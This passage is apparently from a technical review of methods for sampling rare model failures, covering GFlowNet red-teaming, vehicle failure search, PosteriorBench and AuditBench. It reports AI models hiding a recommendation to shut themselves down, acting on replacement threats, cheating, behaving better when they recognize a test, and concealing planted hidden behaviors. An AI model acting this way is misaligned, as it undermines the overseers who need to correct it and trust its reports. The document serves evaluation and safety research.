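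Training a separate PRBO investigator for each behavior mostly failed. Only one of twelve combinations of behavior and target had an appreciable success rate. In 40 of 48 such runs, the investigator never stopped refusing to write the prompts, but removing the refusals beforehand helped in only one of three runs. Training on a group of related behaviors may work better because some of them are easy, and practice on those helps with the hard ones. A different method, which trains against a weakened target and gradually restores the original, did better in all twelve combinations. PRBO was also very sensitive to λ. On the behavior that Burzyński and colleagues used for tuning, the success rate was zero at λ = 0.9, 20% at 1.1 and under 1% at 1.3.

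### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, whereas reward maximization favors only the best object. If the reward is R(x) = p(x) × p(behavior | x), a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior p(x | behavior).

The usual training loss for text, called *trajectory balance*, is

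[log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)]²

Z is a number that the network learns along with q. The loss is zero for every x only if q(x) = R(x) / Z. Since probabilities sum to one, Z must then equal the sum of all rewards, which is p(behavior) for the reward above.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for text, GFlowNets are mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Their practical advantage is that the loss can use any prompt, including ones the current sampler would almost never produce. Without such prompts, a collapsed sampler can go undetected. If q produces only B and Z is 10⁻⁵, the loss on B is zero, and Z equals the lower bound for that sampler. Only a training example of A or C would reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore drew about half their training prompts from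 a buffer of earlier ones, and often sampled the rest at a raised or lowered temperature. A buffer keeps the sampler from stopping producing A, but it can't supply C if the sampler has never produced it.

The reward multiplies a toxicity score by the prompt's probability under a reference language model, each raised to an adjustable power. The two factors are hard to balance. For example, a ten-word request for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy's work and a longer, grammatical request about phishing software had nearly the same toxicity score, but their log-probabilities were −26 and −83. With both powers set to 1, the sampler should generate the shorter request about 10²⁵ times as often.

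The toxicity score favors prompts that produce toxic responses consistently, because it averages the logarithm of the classifier's output over several responses. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 to one response in ten and 0.001 to the rest. The plain average is 0.1, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.002, so the sampler would generate that prompt fifty times less often than the posterior requires.

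The GFlowNet alone did poorly on models with safety training. For example, only 12% of its prompts drew a toxic response from Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues then collected the high-reward prompts it had found and trained a fresh copy of the prompt generator to imitate them, which raised the rate to 85% and took less than 5% of the total training time. Plain reinforcement learning reached 98% by generating almost the same prompt every time, but that prompt drew no toxic responses from nine of ten other models. The retrained generator's prompts worked between 23% and 77% of the time on those ten. However, the imitation step gives every collected prompt equal weight, so the generator is no longer trained to sample prompts in proportion to their reward.

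Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the trouble to Z, which is hard to learn when there are so many possible prompts. An inaccurate Z can drive the sampler onto a few high-reward prompts. Their loss compares two prompts at a time:

[log (q(x₁) / q(x₂)) − log (R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

Z cancels, as it does in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio. The optimal sampler is the same as for trajectory balance, provided q gives every prompt nonzero probability. Because the judge's scores are noisy, Kwon and colleagues also ignored pairs whose rewards were nearly equal.

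Reinforcement learning, the standard GFlowNet and the new method each generated 1,024 prompts for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 92% to 94% of each method's prompts succeeded. When the successful prompts were grouped by similarity of meaning, reinforcement learning had found 3 distinct attacks, the standard GFlowNet about 18 and the new method 134.

Much of this gain came from changing the reward. With the toxicity score alone, both GFlowNet losses led to gibberish that the classifier rated as mildly toxic, and neither found a working attack. Multiplying the score by the reference model's probability, as a posterior requires, yielded 14 distinct attacks with trajectory balance and 20 with the pairwise loss. Kwon and colleagues instead gave zero reward to any prompt whose least likely tokens were too improbable and otherwise ignored the reference model. This raised the counts to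 67 and 108. Among the prompts that pass this filter, the reward doesn't account for how often people type each one, so the sampler's output doesn't show which prompts cause most of the harm in ordinary use.

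## Searching over environments and multi-step interactions

A system's behavior often depends on more than a prompt. A self-driving car responds to the road and to other drivers, and an AI agent responds to its tools, the files it finds and whatever the user writes next. The x in Bayes' rule then stands for the whole situation, which makes the search harder. Positions and speeds are continuous, so x has a probability density and any exact value has probability zero. Each trial requires a simulation, which can take most of a minute. The judge also has to assess the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, because a crash may result from a small error many steps earlier.

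### Scenes and robot tasks

By 2020, researchers in computer vision and robotics were treating this search as Bayesian inference. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searched for scenes that an image classifier would label with a chosen confidence. One classifier identified objects in computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The prior was a distribution over scene descriptions, including each object's position and color. At each step, the sampler changed the description slightly, rendered the picture, ran the classifier and used the Metropolis–Hastings rule to accept or reject the change.

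Almost no scene gives exactly the chosen confidence, so a chain that required an exact match would have nothing to guide it. Booth and colleagues therefore sampled from a relaxed distribution proportional to

p(x) × exp(−[f(x) − c]² / 2σ²)

where f(x) is the classifier's confidence, c is the chosen value and σ is 0.05. If c is 1, a scene with a confidence of 0.9 keeps 14% of its prior weight, and one with a confidence of 0.5 keeps about 2 × 10⁻²². This gives the chain a slope to climb, but it also lets in near misses. A scene at 0.9 that is ten times as common as a scene at 1.0 will get more visits.

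To find mistakes, Booth and colleagues left one shape out of the prior and searched for scenes in which the classifier was sure the shape was present. In one scene with only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. When they removed a small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%. The sampler also found scenes without cylinders that the classifier confidently labeled as containing two, a mistake it never made with high confidence on 15,000 test images. Each run of 500 samples took about half an hour.

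When Booth and colleagues used a prior that produced sharp images of handwritten digits, their sampler rarely found an image for which the classifier assigned equal probability to two digits. Either there were few such images or the sampler couldn't find them. To find out which, they deliberately trained another classifier to make uncertain predictions, and the same sampler then found ambiguous images for all ten pairs of digits they tried. They concluded that the original classifier rarely made uncertain predictions about sharp images. Testers whose searches find nothing can run a similar control by planting the behavior in a copy of the model, although a planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one.

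*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to robots. The prior is a distribution over tasks, such as arrangements of obstacles in a room. The robot's controller turns each task into a trajectory, and a behavior function turns the trajectory into a number, such as its jerkiness or its distance from a straight line. The sampler favors common tasks whose number is close to a target. The tester sets the width of the bell curve through α, roughly the share of ordinary tasks that count as close enough. If the controller makes random choices, the chain samples the task and the random numbers together.

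In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled rooms that a simulated robot crossed from corner to corner in a nearly straight path. A controller trained to imitate example paths mostly passed the obstacles on the left, although nothing in the task favored that side. Many independent restarts gave the same result, so it was unlikely that the sampler had simply got stuck. The controller also steered very close to obstacles, because the researchers had smoothed the example paths in a way that kept them close to the obstacles' corners.

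In another experiment, a robot arm mounted on a table had to reach targets under a T-shaped divider, on either side of it. One controller often failed. Zhou and colleagues sampled the targets it came closest to reaching, and all of them were on the left. This suggested that parts of the arm were catching on the divider when it reached to the right. When they made the controller keep the arm farther from the divider, the targets it reached were spread over both sides.

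A simpler method would be to run N random tasks and keep the k most extreme. Zhou and colleagues found that if N is large compared with k, the selected tasks cluster around the single most extreme case. If N is small, the behavior is barely visible.

### Distributions of vehicle failures

Engineers who test vehicles often put the prior on disturbances, such as sensor errors or changes in a pedestrian's speed. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk and sampled disturbances that led to a collision. Their simulator could compute gradients, so they could use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a kind of MCMC that uses gradients to make long moves. They scored runs without a collision by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.

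Of 20,000 samples from 20 chains, 78% were collisions, compared with 0.05% for plain sampling. All ten collisions from plain sampling came from sensor errors. The chains also produced collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, and some in which the pedestrian walked into a stopped car. The judge's rubric should specify whether that last kind counts as a failure of the car.

Many simulators can't compute gradients. For these, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The model first learns to produce ordinary disturbances. In each round, it generates new ones, the simulator measures how close each comes to causing a failure, and the model trains again on the most dangerous 30% to 50%. The rounds continue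 until the cutoff for that group reaches actual failure.

They compared this method, DiFS, with *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. One test system was a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Getting true failures to compare against took two billion simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The other test system was an F-16's system for avoiding the ground, with 1,200 sensor errors, one for each of six readings at 200 moments. A true failure counts as covered if the method generated at least one failure close to it.

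| System | Method | Hit rate | True failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, the method with the higher hit rate missed nearly all the ways to fail. DiFS may still produce failures in the wrong proportions, because it trains on its own output without reweighting. If one round produces too many failures of one kind, training on them can carry the excess into the next round.

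Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested adaptive stress testing and DiFS on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling took 26 hours to complete 2,000 runs and found no collisions, which implies a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision rate. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in 3.1%, or nine collisions.

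The nine collisions DiFS found were far more plausible than those found by adaptive stress testing. The average log-probability of the disturbances was −1,491 for DiFS and −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, a difference of a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability. Adaptive stress testing rewards likely disturbances, but it also penalizes every run that ends without a collision, and the collisions it found mostly followed a single pattern. To avoid four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

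They chose a distribution that represents the largest sensor errors a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This makes sense for certification, but it means the sampled collisions don't show how a real truck would usually crash.

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners reported already using similar methods, namely MCMC and a form of splitting. They said a key limitation was the large number of dimensions in realistic scenarios.

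### Why weights degenerate over many turns

In a conversation, the user and the model take turns. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a whole trajectory τ as a product:

P(τ) = Πₜ P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) × π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the user's message at turn t, aₜ is the model's response, hₜ₋₁ is everything before that turn, and π is the target model. If the model uses tools, each tool result adds another factor.

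Suppose a tester replaces real users with a simulator, Q, that is better at provoking the behavior. To correct for the change, each conversation needs the weight

w(τ) = Πₜ P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) / Q(uₜ | hₜ₋₁)

The target model's factors cancel because the same model responds in both cases. If the tester also alters the target to make hits more common, as Angell and colleagues did for single responses, those factors no longer cancel, so the product has twice as many terms.

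Even a modest mismatch at each turn becomes enormous when multiplied. Suppose real users push back against the model's answer half the time, independently at each turn, and the simulator does so three-quarters of the time. A turn with a push then has a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and a turn without one has a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2. The average weight is 1 and its variance is 1/3. Over T turns, the average is still 1 but the variance is (4/3)ᵀ − 1. Dividing the number of conversations by (4/3)ᵀ gives a rough effective sample size:

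| Turns | Effective size of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 563 |
| 30 | 1.8 |

After 30 turns, a typical conversation has a weight of about 0.02, so a few conversations with huge weights (up to 2³⁰, about a billion) have to bring the average up to 1. If the sample includes none of these, the estimate will usually be too low, and if it includes one, that conversation will dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse in this way even when the sampler produces many more hits.

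If a sampler drew from the posterior itself, every hit would have the same weight, p(behavior), however long the trajectory. In practice, a sampler makes small errors at every turn, and these multiply and make the weights uneven, even when the errors have nothing to do with the behavior. Another obstacle is that P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) has no known formula for real users, just as p(x) has none for logged prompts.

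Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a similar result for simulators trained on labeled logs. A typical label, such as "frustrated user", describes the whole conversation, so it partly depends on what the logged model did. If such a simulator talks to a new model for T turns and each turn contributes a variance of at least η, the variance of the weights is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1.

The labels also cause bias. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, an assistant recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good product 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time, and the old assistant recommended each equally often. A simulator trained with the label "made a purchase" learns that half of all conversations end in a sale, so it predicts 50% for a new assistant that always recommends the good product, when the true rate would be 80%. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend labels that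 describe users before the conversation, such as "has little patience", or labels updated at each turn from what has happened so far.

The same problem affects collections of hits. A conversation that ended in misbehavior may be a fair posterior sample for the model that took part in it, but its later user messages were replies to that model. A tester who feeds the same messages to a new model uses a different input distribution. OpenAI's deployment simulation limits the problem by having the new model write only one reply, so errors don't build up over many new turns. But with only one new reply, it can't show how the conversation would have developed if the new model had also written the earlier ones.

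### Measuring what a situation contributes

In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how much each feature of a situation changes the rate of misbehavior, rather than searching for a situation that triggers it. They built 11 environments in which a model could act against people's intentions. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could label a security alert about an AI as spam.

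They varied 12 factors in these environments. Six were strategic, meaning that they affect whether misbehavior would serve a goal. These included a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, a threat to replace the AI, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misbehavior, the amount of irrelevant text and the date. For each run, they chose the value of each factor at random, independently of the others. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

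log odds of misbehavior = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b depends on the model and environment, and cᵢ is the effect of factor Fᵢ. The regression is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. An effect of log 2 doubles the odds, which raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. If one factor doubles the odds and another triples them, together they raise a rate from 1% to 5.7%.

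The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behavior. Whether misbehavior would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that consequences weren't strongly influencing the models' behavior, but add that the models may not have detected this factor, because the environments expressed it more subtly than threats or conflicts.

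We can't estimate effects like these from an optimizer's hits, because the optimizer determines how often each factor appears. A representative sample of hits can approximate them. If 80% of hits involve a threat but only half of all inputs do, the behavior is four times as common with a threat as without one. But some of that difference may come from other features that tend to occur with threats in real use, and random assignment separates their effects.

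The regression can miss interactions between factors that a search can find. It adds up the effects of separate factors, so if a threat matters only when a particular instruction is also present, the regression spreads that effect over all the other cases. Estimating every combination separately would be infeasible, since the 12 factors have about 7.4 million combinations and each pair of model and environment had about 2,500 runs on average.

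### The guard against circular analysis

The first versions of the environments produced almost no misbehavior, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised them until some appeared. This creates a risk of *circular analysis*, in which a tester selects a situation because it produced the behavior and then treats the same result as evidence of what caused the behavior.

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, but the threat has no effect and the true misbehavior rate is 1% in every version. If the tester runs each version 100 times, there is an 81% chance that the model will misbehave three or more times in at least one of them. If the tester then removes the threat from that version and runs it another 100 times, the model will misbehave once on average, so the threat will appear to have at least tripled the rate.

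Running the chosen version again with the threat would correct for luck, but not for wording that the tester had adjusted until it worked well with the threat. Removing the threat could then spoil the scenario for reasons unrelated to self-preservation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and kept revisions that raised the average rate of misbehavior. This protects the comparisons between factors, but the researchers still adjusted the environments to produce misbehavior. The absolute rates therefore don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use, and the factors' effects may not carry over to ordinary use either.

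### When a model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently in an artificial environment because it recognizes the environment as a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of runs when it recognizes a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 60% of test runs, the measured rate is 5.2%. If it mistakes only 1% of real tasks for tests, the real rate is 9.9%. More test runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate. Reweighting the results can't correct the error unless some of the test environments could plausibly occur in real use.

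Safety tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six handled the tests worse than the real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong, so some of the poor results may come from models misunderstanding a test's purpose.

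A newer model does seem to respond to being told that it is being tested. In a small experiment that its author calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate, for Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A correction measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

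According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

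Whether a model recognizes that a scenario is staged affects searches as well as measured rates. If recognition suppresses the behavior, a search will move toward scenarios that the model takes for real, which is helpful. But if the model plays along with obviously staged drama, the search will favor more theatrical scenarios.

The most direct remedy is to use real situations. Williams and colleagues found that in deployment simulation, models judged that they were being tested about as often as they did in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. However, OpenAI says that traditional evaluations are still better for severe behaviors that are very rare in real use. For those behaviors, the task itself can reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet,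 so a model could reasonably suspect a test even if every detail of the environment were realistic.

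## Checking how much of the posterior was covered

A count of distinct attacks, like the 134 that Kwon and colleagues found, doesn't measure how many kinds of attack the search missed or how much of the behavior the missed kinds account for. *Coverage* is the share of the posterior that a sampler can reach and that its results represent. In the worked example, a sampler that finds only B covers 87% of occurrences with a single kind of input. A search could find 500 strings that almost nobody types and cover less than 1%.

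Published measures of coverage sometimes measure variety instead. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "Coverage Score", the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search triggered a vulnerability. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's failures into clusters and treats the number of clusters as a sign of how diverse the failures are. Models with higher error rates tended to have more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. But a cluster that accounts for one failure in a million adds as much to the count as one that accounts for half of all failures.

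### The blind spot in a sampler's own hits

Many checks on samplers use only the sampler's own output. One is the *reverse effective sample size*. It gives each hit a weight w, the hit's share × rate divided by its probability under the sampler, and then computes

(average of w)² / (average of w²)

The result is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few of them dominate. A sampler whose hits are all C gives every hit the same weight, so it scores 1 even though it misses 96% of occurrences. Its output is what a perfect sampler would produce if C were the only trigger.

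*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the lower bound on log p(behavior) also fails to detect regions of the posterior that the sampler missed, as do estimates of p(behavior) made by reweighting the sampler's hits. Measures that average over true posterior samples, such as forward KL, can detect the missed regions. If the regions are already known, a tester can also count how often the sampler visits each one. A tester looking for unknown triggers has neither true samples nor a list of regions. Researchers comparing samplers can get true samples by choosing a small model and behaviors that take little compute to recognize.

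### PosteriorBench

Xun and colleagues did this for PosteriorBench, which Transluce released in November 2026. Their billion labeled responses came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the hits among them serve as the true posterior samples. Pairing the 20 prompts with the seven behaviors gave 140 combinations, of which 108 had at least 500 hits. For each behavior, they chose the prompt where it was rarest, the one where it was most common and one in the middle, which gave 21 tasks with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. They kept 250 true hits per task for scoring.

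Each method has to build a sampler for a task, given the original model and a rule that labels responses. Xun and colleagues counted the inferences each method used to build its sampler. Generating a response, computing a response's probability and computing a gradient on a response each count as one inference.

The finished sampler must produce the behavior in at least 10% of its responses and use no more than two inferences per response. Without these limits, plain sampling would get a perfect score. For a behavior with probability 10⁻⁵, the 10% rule requires a sampler to make it 10,000 times as common. A sampler that falls short gets the score of a program that always returns the same hit.

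To keep forward KL from becoming infinite over a single missed hit, Xun and colleagues limited how much any one response can add:

Σ p_S(y) × min{log [p_S(y) / q_S(y)], 50}

With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means that the sampler typically gives a true hit about a twentieth of its proper probability. A score of 25 means it typically gives about one 70-billionth, but over a 50-token response that is an average error of only 0.5 in log probability per token, or a factor of about 1.65.

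The methods that need the least compute leave the model's weights unchanged and add either a system prompt that encourages the behavior or a steering vector that pushes the model's internal activations toward it. These methods improved little after about 100,000 inferences, when their KL divergence was still high. Fine-tuning the model on true hits from plain sampling kept improving and caught up after about a million inferences.

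Xun and colleagues also adapted five training methods from earlier work, including GFlowNets. Most of these train on the sampler's own output, which should contain more hits as the sampler improves. None clearly beat fine-tuning on true hits. The GFlowNet had a lower reverse KL at its largest budget, but by less than one standard error. The adapted methods did worst on the rarest behaviors, where they found few hits to learn from.

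The most accurate method therefore depends on the plain sampling that a sampler is meant to replace. With about four million inferences, half of the fine-tuning runs had 1,221 or fewer true hits to train on.

The results for the "get sandbagged" question show that a high hit rate proves little. The original model uses the swear word in about 5.6 of every 100,000 responses.

| Method | Hit rate | Capped forward KL | Reverse KL |
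|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true hits | 18% | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| GFlowNet | 88% | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Mixture of up to 16 system prompts | 26% | 14.2 | 22.5 |
| Fixed instruction to use the word | 17% | 16.3 | 23.1 |
| System prompt chosen by estimated reverse KL | 28% | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| System prompt chosen by hit rate | 92% | 29.3 | 28.9 |
| Steering vector | 20% | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The system prompt with the 92% hit rate scored worse on both measures than the fixed instruction, which had a hit rate of 17%. The GFlowNet's hits were more realistic than the fine-tuned model's, but the GFlowNet missed more of the posterior. In the responses that Xun and colleagues show, the fine-tuned model explained the phrase and used the word while doing so, as true hits do, whereas the system prompt chosen by estimated reverse KL led to hostile outbursts.

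Poor samplers can also mislead a tester about why a behavior occurs. When someone asks for major social networking tools, the small model mentions ChatGPT in about one response in 20,000. In one true hit, the model listed ChatGPT under AI tools. But one of the chosen system prompts made the model introduce itself as ChatGPT, which is a different fault.

Xun and colleagues tested several ways to improve low-compute samplers. Choosing system prompts by estimated reverse KL worked better than choosing them by hit rate. Combining up to 16 of the best prompts lowered forward KL further and left reverse KL about the same, so the mixture covered more of the posterior without becoming less realistic.

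*Composition* averages the sampler's next-token probabilities with the original model's for the first few tokens, and then the original model finishes the response alone. This lowered both divergences for every method it was tried on, which suggests that the samplers had been steering too strongly toward the behavior.

Scores also depend on the rule requiring a 10% hit rate. At about half a million inferences, lowering the requirement to 1% cut fine-tuning's average forward KL from 10.0 to 4.6, because the researchers could submit versions from earlier in training. Fine-tuning remained the best of the training methods, and few of the earlier methods' failed runs met the lower threshold.

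The problems also occur in larger models. When Xun and colleagues tried the low-compute methods on two tasks each for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, the KL was still high. They also tested the two WeirdChat behaviors on the small model, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, partly because KL adds up over the tokens of a longer response. Directly telling the model to encourage suicide never reached the 10% hit rate.

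All these tests sample responses to fixed prompts, so they don't measure whether a method can find the prompts that trigger a behavior. Xun and colleagues suggested adding simulated users but didn't test this. Delecki and colleagues ran a similar test on inputs in their lunar-lander experiment, where they compared generated disturbances with true failures. A test like this for chatbots would need a very large sample of prompts from a stated distribution, and its results would hold only for that distribution.

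### Estimating the unseen share

PosteriorBench includes a control that returns a random one of the true hits collected for fine-tuning, without training on them. Each is a perfect posterior sample, but none of the 250 held-out hits for any task was among them, so the control got the worst possible forward KL, 50. There are so many possible responses that even a thousand true hits cover almost none of the posterior if each exact string counts separately. A list of hits can cover a useful share only after someone groups them into types, such as "asks for a list" or "quotes a film".

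A simple formula then estimates how much is still missing. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

estimated unseen share = (types seen exactly once) / (number of hits)

Suppose a sampler produces 40 hits and 12 types appear only once. The estimate is then that about 12/40, or 30%, of further hits should belong to new types. This is because if we set one hit aside, its type is missing from the other 39 only if that type appeared once, which is true of 12 of the 40 hits.

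Forty hits give only a rough estimate of the unseen share. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes an upper bound of exp(−ε²n) on the chance that this share is at least ε above its average over repeated samples of n hits. For 40 hits, the bound is 5% when ε is 0.27. So even if the average were exactly 30%, the bound couldn't rule out an unseen share of 57% at 95% confidence.

The estimate also depends on how hits are grouped into types. It approaches 100% if every wording is its own type, because nearly all hits then appear once, and it is zero if all hits are one type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by surface form counts paraphrases as separate types, which inflates the estimate. A tester should choose the grouping rule before counting. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to cases that appear in the data but too rarely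 to support reliable predictions.

The formula assumes independent draws from one distribution. Neighboring samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so types repeat and the estimate tends to be too low. Software testers face a related problem with *fuzzers*, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs to expose bugs, because many fuzzers choose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated program behaviors as species and applied ecologists' formulas to such a fuzzer. Over 8.2 months of total running time on six programs, the estimates became less biased as the number of inputs grew.

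However, the Good–Turing estimate describes only the distribution that produced the hits. If a sampler can write only C, its 40 hits contain no type that appears once, so the estimated unseen share is zero even though the sampler has missed 96% of occurrences. Böhme's estimates have the same limit because they cover only species within the fuzzer's own search space. A low estimate means that running the same sampler for longer would find little new.

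When the draws do come from the input distribution, the same idea can help a developer decide when to stop testing. Someone who checks the estimate after every run and stops once it looks low will often stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound on the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure, and this bound remains valid however often the developer checks. The chance is calculated over all sessions, not just hits.

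The method works like a series of bets. To show that this chance is below u, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and multiplies it after each session by

1 + λ(u − Z)

Z is 1 if the session shows a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the chance of a new type is still u or more, the gambler doesn't gain on average, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below u. (The full method averages over many values of λ and many starting points.)

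Even with the largest bets and no new failures, reaching 20 dollars takes about 3/u sessions, the same number as the rule for zero hits gives. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions whose failures fell into 538 types. With every session fully labeled, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than one new session in ten would bring a new type of failure. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take at least 300,000 sessions.

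The guarantee can carry over from the test distribution to the deployment distribution if the tester knows how much more common each task is in deployment, and if this ratio has an upper limit. The ratio has no upper limit if the sampler never writes C. Drawing a tenth of the test tasks from the deployment distribution would cap the ratio at 10.

### AuditBench

Researchers can test a search by planting a behavior in a model and checking whether the search finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, March 2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

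The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training models on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit to it. In their announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut confessions by document-trained models from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

AuditBench, unlike PosteriorBench, tests whether an investigator can identify a behavior without being told what to look for. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target and then makes ten guesses, and a judge counts a success if any guess is right. The investigator can succeed without finding every input that triggers the behavior. But because the researchers planted the behaviors, they can count the ones it misses.

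The investigator always had ordinary chat access. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 setups by adding different tools, with 16 runs per model for each setup. These are some of the results:

| Added tool | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Batches of responses with a forced opening | 51.6% |
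| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

For the top three tools, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had the same techniques but no helper, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the investigator never used it. The honesty tool did harm because models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

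Having the target write user messages was especially useful for finding a trigger. Models that favored Anthropic researchers tended to write messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated users from different labs. With this tool, the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

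Success also varied with how the researchers trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger protection. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say it is unclear which group best represents future models. They also warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally, because narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model.

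A later tool, the introspection adapter, is a small set of extra weights trained to make a model describe what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. In the current AuditBench figures, the best earlier tool has a success rate of 58.0%, so the lead may be only about one point. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

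### Checks for a real search

One practical check is to run methods that work differently and compare what they find. In AuditBench, the investigator did slightly worse overall with Petri's transcripts than without them, but it succeeded on different behaviors. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them. For a behavior in which the model withheld information to protect animals, the figures were 37 and 60. Judging by overall scores alone would have meant dropping Petri and missing more cases of deference.

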